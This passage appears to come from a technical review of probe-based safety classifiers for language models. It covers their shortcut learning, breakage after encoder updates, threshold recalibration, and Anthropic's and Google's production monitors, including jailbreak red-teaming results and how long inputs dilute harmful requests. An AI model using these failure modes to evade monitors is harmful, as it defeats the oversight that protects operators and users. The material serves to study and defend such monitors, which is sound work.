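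They did rule out several others. Probes on the first, middle and last layers caught between 23% and 46% of AdvBench requests after training on BeaverTailsEval. Language models with and without instruction training gave similar results. Logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly as the original classifier on harmless rewrites of malicious requests. Wang and colleagues infer that superficial learning is inherent to probing. That goes too far, because all these variants learned from the same kind of data, in which malicious and ordinary prompts came from different collections. Their comparison with a word-counting classifier is similarly limited, because it covered only held-out prompts from the training collections.

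### Changing the harm and the phrasing separately

The rewriting experiment is more informative because it changes one thing at a time. It fits the two-by-two design for testing feature interactions, but one cell is missing. These are the shares flagged by a Llama 3.1 8B probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca.

| | Original phrasing | New phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Nearly all | Not tested |
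| Harmless request | 79% | 4% |

Removing the harm lowered the share of requests flagged by about 20 percentage points, and then changing the phrasing lowered it by another 75, so phrasing clearly had a large effect on this probe. The missing cell is harmful requests in the new phrasing. If the probe failed to flag those, it would be little more than a detector of AdvBench's style. If it did flag them, it would be responding to harm as well, and its main fault would be false alarms on harmless requests in the old style.

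Filling that cell would also help show whether the rewriting had side effects. GPT-4o wrote the new phrasings, and another OpenAI model had generated Alpaca, so the rephrased prompts may have passed partly because they resembled Alpaca's style. The harmless versions may also be odd, because GPT-4o was instructed to use substitutes that sounded like the original words, such as "book" for "bomb" and "lauder clothes" for "launder money".

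To test whether the probes reacted to trigger words, Wang and colleagues used the safe prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words in harmless senses, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts. However, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found that probes trained on XSTest itself clearly beat text-only classifiers on it.

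Wang and colleagues also asked three of the language models directly whether prompts were harmful. The models were right at least 96.5% of the time on each of four collections (Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench), which suggests that they represent harmfulness in some form that the probes did not use. But vocabulary alone could be enough to classify many of the prompts in these collections. The researchers did not report the models' answers on the harmless rewrites or on XSTest, the two sets designed to prevent classification by vocabulary.

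### Surface baselines on outside data

Kadadekar matched topics but did not test a word-count classifier. Wang and colleagues tested one, but they drew their two classes from different sources rather than matching topics. A stronger test would match topics, compare the head with a classifier that uses only surface features, and use test data from a source absent from training.

Classifiers that use only surface features can perform surprisingly well. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count classifier had an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass a model's safety training). In one of Li and colleagues' tests, which varied the chatbot's persona, response length alone reached 0.995 with a Llama model. When a baseline does that well, the test can provide almost no evidence that a probe has learned anything else.

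Probes can outperform word counts on outside data. Li and colleagues trained probes and a word-count classifier to recognise harmful requests, then tested them on prompts from another source without retraining. The probes scored 0.873 to 0.886, and the word-count classifier scored 0.607. This is good evidence that activations can carry information about harm beyond vocabulary, contrary to the broadest reading of Wang and colleagues' results. The probes' lead could still come partly from phrasing that word counts do not capture.

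*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) reports a similar advantage on the different task of finding unsafe items that an existing safety classifier had missed. In all six comparisons, a probe caught at least 21.6 percentage points more of these items than a model using words and character sequences.

Testing on one outside source can be misleading if that source is unusually easy or hard. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) instead left out each of 17 datasets in turn and trained on the rest. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when they did not. On three other models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

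Eleven of the 17 datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe could learn the label by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the activations 89% of the time. Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, but accuracy on left-out datasets fell by another 1.75 points. Some of those directions apparently also help to detect malicious prompts.

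Varied training data seems to help. Fomin's probe, trained each time on all the datasets except the one being tested, caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench. With the same language model, Wang and colleagues' probes caught at most 42% of AdvBench and 29% of HarmBench. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments differ in other ways and some of Fomin's training datasets may contain requests much like AdvBench's.

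Kadadekar's difference of means also lost accuracy on new sources. It scored at least 0.754 on Aegis when fitted to Aegis training data, but between 0.548 and 0.682 when fitted to either of the human-labelled datasets.

Better transfer does not prove that a probe has learned what harm is. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) added a short instruction after each request, asking the language model to classify the request, and had the probe read the activations at that point. This raised the average AUC on left-out datasets by up to about four points. On Llama and Gemma, asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign".

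### Training on matched examples

The controls that expose a confound can also be used as training data. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, had the language model Claude write pairs of harmful and harmless requests that share almost all their words. In one pair, the harmful request asks which printer makes passable "twenty pound notes" at home, and the harmless one asks about "stage money". If a word kept appearing in only the harmful or only the harmless requests, later pairs used it in the other kind. Probes trained on such pairs still improved as the number of labels and the size of the language model grew, so they can learn distinctions that depend on a few words in context.

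Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, measured how much matching helps. Their probes look for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email or web page so that an AI agent will follow them. In the standard test, a classifier had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 using only seven numbers for position in the conversation and length of text, with no information about what the text said.

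The researchers then added harmless examples to the training data, using both the same conversation without the injection and a harmless notice in the injection's formatting. They also added attacks without the special formatting, so that formatting alone would not predict the label. The classifier did not change. The table gives the share of each kind of text flagged at the default threshold, as the median over six language models.

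| Test text | Standard training | Matched training |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation, no injection | 59% | 17% |
| Harmless notice in the same formatting | 95% | 11% |
| Attack in plain text, familiar application | 97% | 96% |
| Attack in plain text, new application | 89% | 58% |

The first three rows cover applications that were in the probe's training data, such as banking or office email. In these applications, matching removed most of the false alarms with almost no loss of recall. Only the training data changed, so this is strong evidence that superficial learning is not inherent to probing. In a new application, however, the matched probe missed 42% of the plain-text attacks. Its scores were lower overall there, so a new threshold may recover some of the lost recall. A developer should recheck both false alarms and misses before using the probe in another product.

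## What happens when the encoder is replaced

A new encoder, like a new kind of text, is a reason to recheck a head, because the head's weights only suit the embeddings that one encoder produces. Operators don't always choose when the encoder changes. OpenAI, for example, tells developers that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and that rules they build on its scores may need recalibration.

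Two studies disagree sharply about how much an encoder update harms a classifier. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated updates by altering embeddings, and a toxicity head then did no better than guessing. Tsatsos ran unchanged probes on real successors of four language models, and the probes ranked prompts about as well as before. The real updates are better evidence, and the collapse in the simulation doesn't follow from Sahoo and Jain's own formulas. But a head that ranks messages as well after an update as before can still flag many times more safe ones.

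### The simulated updates

Sahoo and colleagues took 10,000 comments, half of them toxic, from Civil Comments, a collection of news-site comments rated by crowdworkers. They used the last token's activations in two Qwen language models, scaled to length 1, as embeddings. A linear head trained on these embeddings had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90. They then kept the head fixed and altered the test embeddings in three ways, with σ setting the size of the change.

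- Gaussian drift adds a separate random number, with standard deviation σ, to every coordinate of every embedding.
- Directional drift adds one fixed vector of length σ to all embeddings.
- Subspace drift applies one approximate rotation, by σ × 90°, to all embeddings.

The embeddings were scaled back to length 1 after each change. According to the abstract, AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50 at σ = 0.02. The detailed results give an AUC of 0.4975 at σ = 0.028 and about the same up to σ = 0.10. All three kinds of drift had roughly the same effect.

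Accuracy fell to 51.7%, but the head's mean confidence (the probability it assigns to the label it predicts) fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Sahoo and colleagues report that 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8, but also that confident errors made up 38.4% of all test comments. At this accuracy, that would be about 80% of the errors, so the exact share is uncertain.

### How a head can be wrong and confident

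The head's confidence depends only on how far the total w·z + b is from zero, and nothing in the calculation checks whether the embedding came from the encoder that the head was trained on. The two-dimensional head from earlier, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1, passed the harmless message B with a score of 0.27. If an encoder update moves B from (0.5, 1.0) to (2.0, 0.5), the total becomes 4 − 0.5 − 1 = 2.5 and the score rises to 0.92, so the head flags a harmless message with 92% confidence.

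Random changes to embeddings can push a total across zero and leave it far on the wrong side. This can ruin accuracy without lowering average confidence much, so an operator who watches only average confidence would miss the failure. Sahoo and colleagues are right about this regardless of how much real updates change embeddings.

### Checking the collapse against the formulas

Sahoo and colleagues describe a σ of 0.02 as 2% of the embedding's length and about 1° of movement. For Gaussian drift, neither is correct. Noise of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates adds up to a vector of length

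0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60,

or 60% of the embedding's length. Random noise in so many dimensions is almost at right angles to the embedding, so the embedding turns by arctan(0.60), about 31°. A turn of 1° would need a σ of about 0.0006.

Even 31° of noise shouldn't reduce this head's accuracy to chance. The paper's appendix assumes a typical total of 1 and a weight vector of length √896, so the noise changes the total by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.60. It then computes a signal-to-noise ratio of 1/0.60² ≈ 2.79 and treats classification as no better than chance below a ratio of about 3. But a total of 1 is 1.67 standard deviations from zero, so the noise leaves the classification unchanged about 95% of the time. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve and the AUC starts at 0.85, this much noise lowers it to about 0.80.

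The noise could do more damage if the head relies on directions in which the embeddings naturally vary little. However, to bring the AUC within sampling error of 0.50, the noise in the total would need to be more than 15 times the normal spread of totals within each class. Totals that large would push mean confidence close to 1, but Sahoo and colleagues report that mean confidence fell.

The result for directional drift is even harder to explain. If v is the fixed vector's direction, then before rescaling

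w·(z + σv) + b = (w·z + b) + σ w·v.

Every total changes by the same amount, so the order of the texts stays the same and the AUC can't change. Rescaling makes the changes slightly unequal, because the new lengths differ between texts. For a random v and σ = 0.028, the lengths differ by only about 0.1%, which would normally reorder very few texts. A coding error is one possible explanation. For instance, the altered embeddings may have skipped the standardisation that the head expects. This is a guess, but somebody could check it in the public code.

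Sahoo and colleagues caution that their simulated drift may not resemble that of real updates, and they list the size of real drift as an open question. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they say that the simulation probably underestimates the danger.

They also conclude that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes toxic and safe comments harder to separate. But they compared a base model of 0.6 billion parameters with an instruction-tuned one of 4 billion, so the difference in size could explain the result. Tsatsos compared models of equal size and found the opposite. Probes trained on the instruction-tuned models had AUCs 0.016 to 0.052 higher than those trained on their base models.

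### Unchanged probes on real successors

Tsatsos trained probes on four base models with XSTest, whose 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts share many alarming words. Tsatsos then applied each probe to the activations of two successors to its base model. One was the developer's own instruction-tuned model, and the other was a distilled model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model R1. Every test used types of prompt that were absent from the probe's training data.

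To measure how much the models had changed, Tsatsos calculated how far the safety direction had rotated. This direction is the line from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones. The table gives each AUC, with the rotation in brackets.

| Base model | On the base model | On the distilled model | On the instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.875 (35°) | 0.872 (34°) |
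| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.897 (35°) | 0.925 (24°) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.903 (31°) | 0.926 (17°) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.942 (31°) | 0.938 (17°) |

The changes in AUC range from −0.011 to +0.027. On OR-Bench, a separate set of prompts that Tsatsos never used for training, they range from −0.015 to +0.053. Reusing the old probe gave a slightly lower XSTest AUC, by 0.006 to 0.033, than training a new one on the successor would have. With only 450 prompts, the estimates are imprecise, and the AUC for the distilled maths model could have fallen by about 0.045.

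The distilled successors had changed a lot. In a preliminary run, their activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.96 with the base models' activations for the same prompts, or angles of 16° to 38°. Real distillation therefore moved activations about as far as the Gaussian noise at σ = 0.02, without any collapse.

### Why a shared change preserves the ranking

An updated encoder processes every text with the same new weights, so the embeddings of similar texts tend to shift in similar ways, whereas Gaussian noise shifts each embedding independently. The totals below are invented to illustrate the difference for a head that flags any total above zero.

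| Message | Before | Same change to all | Independent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Safe 2 | −1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Unsafe 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| Unsafe 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| AUC | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The independent changes are, on average, less than half as large as the shared change, yet they destroy the ranking. The shared change leaves the ranking perfect but causes the head to flag all four messages.

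A rotation changes the ranking somewhat. Suppose the safe and unsafe embeddings form two round clouds of equal size, and the safety direction turns by θ away from the probe's weights. The distance between the clouds' averages along the probe's weights shrinks to cos θ times its original value, while the spread stays the same. At 30°, 87% of the separation remains, which would lower an AUC of 0.93 to about 0.90.

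On the distilled models, Tsatsos's probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation available to a newly trained probe, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Part of the rotation was probably at right angles to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score. Directions unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts. An auditor can therefore infer little from a large rotation about whether the probe still works.

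### Updates that damaged the ranking

Other probes did worse after real updates. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes for four tasks on two language models. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, was nearly harmless. AUC fell by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases and never dropped below 0.70. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, caused a fall of that size in 43% of cases, or 54% when the model was already quantised. After either kind of fine-tuning, about 14% of probes had an AUC below 0.70.

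How often performance fell depended heavily on the task. Across all updates, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, 36% for those that detect harmful requests and 8% for the probe trained on XSTest. Tsatsos's results may be unusually favourable because that work also trained on XSTest.

The choice of layer probably also explains some of the disagreement. Duan counted results from six fixed layers, while Tsatsos used the layers that worked best on the base model. Shire and Kim (2026) found the same pattern within one study, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. AUC changed by at most 0.006 at the layers they had selected but fell by up to 0.106 at others.

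The information about harm usually survives fine-tuning. In 42 cases that Duan examined, a probe retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also repaired probes without labels, by running the same prompts through both models and fitting a linear map from the new activations to the old. This worked for all 111 probes that needed repair, although Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered as little as half of the lost AUC or raised the probe's AUC above 0.70.

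### When the ranking holds but the threshold fails

To measure what an operator would notice, Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of safe prompts, then kept both probe and threshold fixed across 16 real updates. They tested two of the updates on two datasets, giving 18 results. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of these and fell by more than half in one.

| Update | AUC before and after | Change in false positive rate | Recall before and after |
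|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruction-tuned | 0.917, 0.911 | 17.4 times | 40%, 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruction-tuned | 0.920, 0.921 | 6.8 times | 41%, 68% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruction-tuned | 0.909, 0.913 | 1.6 times | 37%, 43% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.981, 0.981 | 2.3 times | 77%, 84% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.978, 0.973 | 0.055 times | 74%, 37% |

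In the first row, the average false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table's 17.4 is an average of ratios over many random splits, so it differs from the ratio of these two averages.) A modest increase in every score is enough to cause this. If safe scores follow a bell curve, a threshold with a 1% false positive rate is 2.3 standard deviations above their average. Raising all scores by 1.3 standard deviations puts 15% of the safe prompts above the threshold and leaves the AUC unchanged.

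The failure in the last row is more dangerous because the filter silently lost half its recall. Users complain about blocked messages, but few people report harmful messages that get through.

A similar problem appears in Tsatsos's results. At the default threshold of 0.5, the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that sound alarming on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models, even though the AUC had hardly changed.

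A threshold can also fail when the encoder hasn't changed. Tsatsos set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but at those thresholds the probes caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's harmful prompts. An operator who changes the encoder and the test data at the same time can't tell which change caused a new error rate.

### The faults a probe keeps

A probe can survive an update and still detect harm poorly. Tsatsos compared each base-model probe with a text-only classifier that uses short character sequences. The table shows each probe's lead in AUC over that classifier on both test sets, and the share of OR-Bench prompts the probe flagged at the default threshold.

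| Base model | Lead on XSTest | Lead on OR-Bench | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless but alarming prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.15 | 0.11 | 67% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.03 | 59% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.17 | 0.06 | 70% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 81% | 29% |

The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so most of their false alarms came from prompts that merely sound harmful. This partly agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that probes rely on trigger words. An unchanged AUC on the successor encoder may therefore mean that the probe still detects alarming language as well as before.

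### A successor or an unrelated encoder

Most of the models in these tests started from the weights of the model they replaced, so they kept much of its structure. An encoder trained from scratch can arrange its coordinates in any order, so the old head would apply its weights to the wrong coordinates even if the new encoder places the same texts near each other. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.01, so the head would keep about 1% of the separation.

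*Cross-Version Compatibility of TESSERA Embeddings Through Lightweight Translation* (Yang and Feng, 2026) gives an example from outside safety. TESSERA is an encoder for satellite data, and all its releases produce 128 numbers per location. A head trained on version 2 classified four types of land cover with 93.7% accuracy. On embeddings from version 1.1, its accuracy was 6.1%, and there was no error message because the input had the right length. An operator therefore can't tell from the version number whether a replacement encoder is compatible with an existing head.

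A converter can recover much of the lost accuracy. Yang and Feng trained a small network to turn version 1.1 embeddings into approximate version 2 embeddings, using locations for which they had both. With the converter, accuracy rose to 91.7%.

For language models, Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, moved probes between six models from four families. They fitted a rotation from one model's activations to another's using 600 unlabelled sentences. To compare a moved probe with one trained directly on the new model, they used

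retention = (AUC of moved probe − 0.5) / (AUC of new probe − 0.5).

Retention was between 94% and 99.5% for tasks that depend only on the prompt, such as detecting harmful requests. It was lower for predicting whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user, partly because the models themselves behave differently.

In both studies, the converter that reproduced the embeddings most closely did not always give the best results with the head. At new sites, one of Yang and Feng's converters had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 but an accuracy of only 60%, while another had a similarity of 0.88 and an accuracy of 78%. Alpman and Altun found that more flexible maps matched the new model's activations better than a rotation did but gave lower AUCs. An operator should therefore judge a converter by the head's errors on labelled texts.

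Alpman and Altun recommend retraining the classifier instead whenever the original labelled texts are available. Outsiders who use LionGuard 2's public weights can't do this because they lack most of its training data. If OpenAI retired the encoder, they would need a converter, and they would have to collect embeddings from both encoders before the old one was shut down. A developer who had received only embeddings of restricted images from a body such as NCMEC would also lack the originals, and would have to ask that body to run the new encoder on them.

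### What to re-test after an update

Ranking, threshold and calibration can fail separately, and each needs different data to test.

| Property | What to measure | Data needed | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | AUC | Labelled safe and unsafe texts | Retrain the head or fit a converter |
| Threshold | False positive rate and recall | Safe texts for the first, unsafe texts for the second | Set a new threshold |
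| Calibration | Gap between scores and actual rates of harm | Labelled texts in realistic proportions | Refit the conversion from totals to probabilities |

The easiest useful test is to keep a fixed set of safe texts, run them through the new encoder and count how many the head flags. Shire and Kim tried this at many layers, including ones that no operator would choose. The test detected 94% of the cases in which the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89% of the others. A check for large falls in AUC detected 2%.

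*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a monitor that compares the scores of incoming texts with a stored sample of earlier scores. The monitor can run continuously, but a change in what users write can trigger it even if the encoder stays the same. Scoring a fixed set of texts with both the old and new encoders isolates the effect of the replacement.

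Setting a new threshold using 1,000 stored safe prompts brought Shire and Kim's average false positive rates back to between 0.98% and 1.02%, for a target of 1%. It didn't always restore recall. For the Mistral update in the first row of their results, recall was 40% before the update and 35% at the new threshold. The operator therefore also needs labelled unsafe texts.

The stored safe texts must resemble real traffic. When Alpman and Altun set the threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a different collection, their moved probes flagged 31% of XSTest's safe prompts. Probes trained directly on the new model flagged 27%, so most of the error came from the choice of prompts. The texts must also be labelled carefully. With 1,000 texts and a target of flagging 1%, the threshold depends on roughly the ten highest scores, so ten high-scoring harmful texts mislabelled as safe could raise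 it above the score of every safe text.

Input formatting needs checking too. Some of the updates Shire and Kim tested also changed the default instructions that the software places before the user's prompt. Probes read the resulting activations, so their scores can change even if the model's weights do not.

Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier after every model update. Their experiment doesn't establish that this is always necessary, but it's sensible for an operator who has the labelled texts, because a small classifier takes little time to train. The retrained classifier still needs its own threshold and the same tests as the old one.

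Those tests should include separate results for each group and language. Suppose 90% of a platform's safe messages are in standard English and 10% are in Singlish. After an update, the operator sets a new threshold that flags 1% of safe messages overall. That overall rate could come from flagging 1% of each, or from flagging 0.5% of the standard English messages and 5.5% of the Singlish ones.

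## Probes at Anthropic and Google: long inputs and deliberate evasion

A company that runs its own chatbot can monitor it cheaply with a probe, which reuses the language model's activations, whereas a separate guard model has to process the whole conversation again. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate the difference for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. A linear probe that reads 4,096 numbers from each of 46 layers needs one multiplication and one addition per number, or

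2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token.

Even a small guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini, have built probes for their own products. Both had to deal with people who try to evade the filter, and Google also studied harmful requests buried in very long inputs. Ordinary benchmarks rarely test evasion or very long inputs.

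### Anthropic's two-stage filter

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the company's first filter of this family, which used one guard model for the user's prompt and another for Claude's response. Its main purpose was to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic reports that it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Each guard model checked only one side of the conversation, so the filter could miss an exchange in which neither side looked harmful alone.

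The newer system works in three steps:

1. A linear probe scores every exchange while Claude writes its response.
2. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a guard model fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads both sides of the exchange.
3. The system combines the two totals as z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_guard and refuses if z is too high.

Suppose the system refuses when z is above zero (the actual threshold is not public). If a disguised request gets a total of −4 from the guard model but 6 from the probe, z is 3.3 − 1.8 = 1.5 and the system still refuses. If a student's chemistry question gets 3 from the probe and −5 from the guard model, z is −0.6 and Claude answers it.

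Cunningham and colleagues ran the system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal. Out of a million exchanges, that is 55,000 escalated and 500 flagged for refusal. False alarms can make up 99% of the probe's escalations because each one only adds some computation.

A miss by the probe is more serious, because the guard model never sees the exchange. In a test on about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, roughly 1.4% got a harmful answer past the best probe working alone. The researchers had set that probe's threshold to refuse only 0.1% of ordinary chats, so a probe that escalates 5.5% of traffic should miss fewer attacks.

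### Training a probe to score unfinished text

The probe has to score each token as it arrives, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange and a harmless one can begin with the same words. If the probe were trained to match the exchange's label at every token, it would learn to score that shared beginning at 0.5.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to avoid this. They averaged the probe's totals over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token could not trigger a flag. They also weighted the training loss at each position t by

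exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ),

where z̄ₜ is the averaged total at that position and the sum runs over all positions s. If the averaged totals at three positions are −3, −2 and 4, the weights are 0.001, 0.002 and 0.997. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore give the innocent beginning a low score almost without penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weights heavily penalise any single stretch that scores high. Using both changes let through fewer attacks than using either alone.

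### Red-teaming results

Red-teaming means paying or asking people to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for a technique that would make Claude answer eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues call a technique a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

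| System | Computing cost | Real traffic refused | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for prompt and response | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| One guard that reads both sides | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Small guard, then larger guard | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then guard | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The probe system costs about a fortieth as much as the single guard that reads both sides of the conversation, and Anthropic puts its overhead at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

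The probe system's refusal rate was 0.05%, compared with 0.073% for the older design when the researchers rebuilt it for this comparison. Anthropic's larger figure, an 87% drop, uses the first system's reported rate of 0.38%. Both intermediate systems refused less than the probe system.

The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the last three systems. If the probe system were exactly as vulnerable as the pair of guards in the third row, we would expect an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and one or none almost half the time. The evidence that reading both sides helps is stronger. The three systems that read both sides had a total of 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate guards. This comparison is still rough, because Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards between rounds.

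Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the probe system, and none found a universal jailbreak, defined here as a technique that gets sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. But elsewhere in the paper, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works consistently on a majority of the questions. The one high-risk vulnerability worked on at least six of the eight, so it seems to qualify under that definition.

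A bounty programme can also miss jailbreaks that more determined attackers find. The programme's participants found no technique that got all eight questions answered against the pair of guards either. Expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, although they needed automated tools and substantial effort.

Red-teaming also does not cover traffic that never reaches the filter. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors during an 11-month period when its bioweapon classifiers were switched off. An auditor should therefore check which traffic a filter receives as well as how accurately it scores that traffic.

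### How averaging hides a short passage

For their offline comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues cut exchanges to 20,000 tokens. Gemini accepts inputs about fifty times as long, enough for several code repositories. A probe produces one total per token, so its designer has to choose how to combine them into a single score, a step called pooling. The simplest choice is the average:

s = (1/n) Σ (w·xⱼ + b),

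where xⱼ holds the activations at token j and n is the number of tokens.

Suppose an input of n tokens contains a 50-token harmful request. Each token in the request scores +4, and each harmless token scores −1. The average score is then −1 + 250/n. The table compares this average with the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, using a threshold of zero.

| Input length in tokens | Average over the whole input | Highest ten-token average |
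|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 250 | 0 | 4 |
| 1,000 | −0.75 | 4 |
| 900,000 | −0.9997 | 4 |

At 900,000 tokens, the harmful input scores only 0.0003 higher than a completely harmless one. Lowering the threshold would not help in practice, because scores for harmless inputs vary by far more than that.

### Google's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured this problem on requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained their probes on 3,175 examples, almost all short prompts. For the long test inputs, they placed a request before, after or among whole code repositories. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

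| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, highest single token | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 70.5% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
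| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

The averaging probe missed 99.1% of the long attacks but only 13.7% of the short ones. An attention probe still missed 87.9% of the long attacks, even though it learns to give some tokens more weight than others, which should help it find the passage that matters. The probable cause is that hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens, each with a small weight, can together outweigh one short passage.

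Taking the highest-scoring token prevents dilution but creates false alarms, because a single token scoring +6 is enough to flag otherwise harmless text. Averaging over ten tokens avoids this false alarm. If the nine tokens around it each score −1, the average is (6 − 9)/10 = −0.3 and the input passes. The harmful request in the earlier example scores +4 on each of 50 consecutive tokens, so its ten-token average is still +4.

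For their preferred probe, Kramár and colleagues combined the two ideas. It computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens,

v̄ₜ = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ,

where vⱼ is the score of token j, αⱼ is its weight, and both sums cover the ten tokens ending at t. The highest window average becomes the score of the whole input. This cut the miss rate on long attacks to 3.0% and flagged 1.2% of harmless long inputs.

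Any maximum becomes riskier as inputs get longer, because there are more chances for a false alarm. If each harmless window has a chance q of exceeding the threshold, and the windows are independent, the chance that at least one of N does so is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

With q at one in a million, a 100-token prompt with ten separate windows has a 0.001% chance of a false alarm, while a 900,000-token input with 90,000 windows has an 8.6% chance. Neighbouring windows are similar, so the real increase is smaller. An auditor should still measure the false positive rate separately for each range of lengths, since a rate measured on short chats can be much too low for long documents.

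Anthropic's probe also responds to a high local average, because it keeps a moving average while Claude writes and the system can intervene at any point. When Kramár and colleagues applied a moving average to their linear probe, it missed 1.7% of long attacks but flagged 13.6% of harmless long inputs. Anthropic's probe might do better, since its training penalises isolated high scores and it can use every layer, but nobody has published results for it on inputs this long.

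Training on long inputs also worked (fifth row), but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Google got most of the benefit at a much lower cost through its choice of pooling.

Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage. The system uses the probe's verdict alone when its score is very low or very high, and passes only the uncertain cases to Flash. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, the probe never refuses an exchange without the guard model. The researchers compared the options using a weighted error that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. With 8% of inputs going to Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of uncertainty overlap. According to the paper's text, one probe outperformed all the language models, but in its results table both Flash (2.04%)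 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%) have lower errors than any probe.

### A nearest-neighbour filter on long prompts

Long inputs also cause problems for filters without a trained head. kNNGuard stores 50 allowed and 50 forbidden example prompts and scores a new prompt by a weighted vote among the 13 most similar ones. It does this twice, once with a language model's activations at the last token and once with embeddings from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and relies mainly on the more decisive result.

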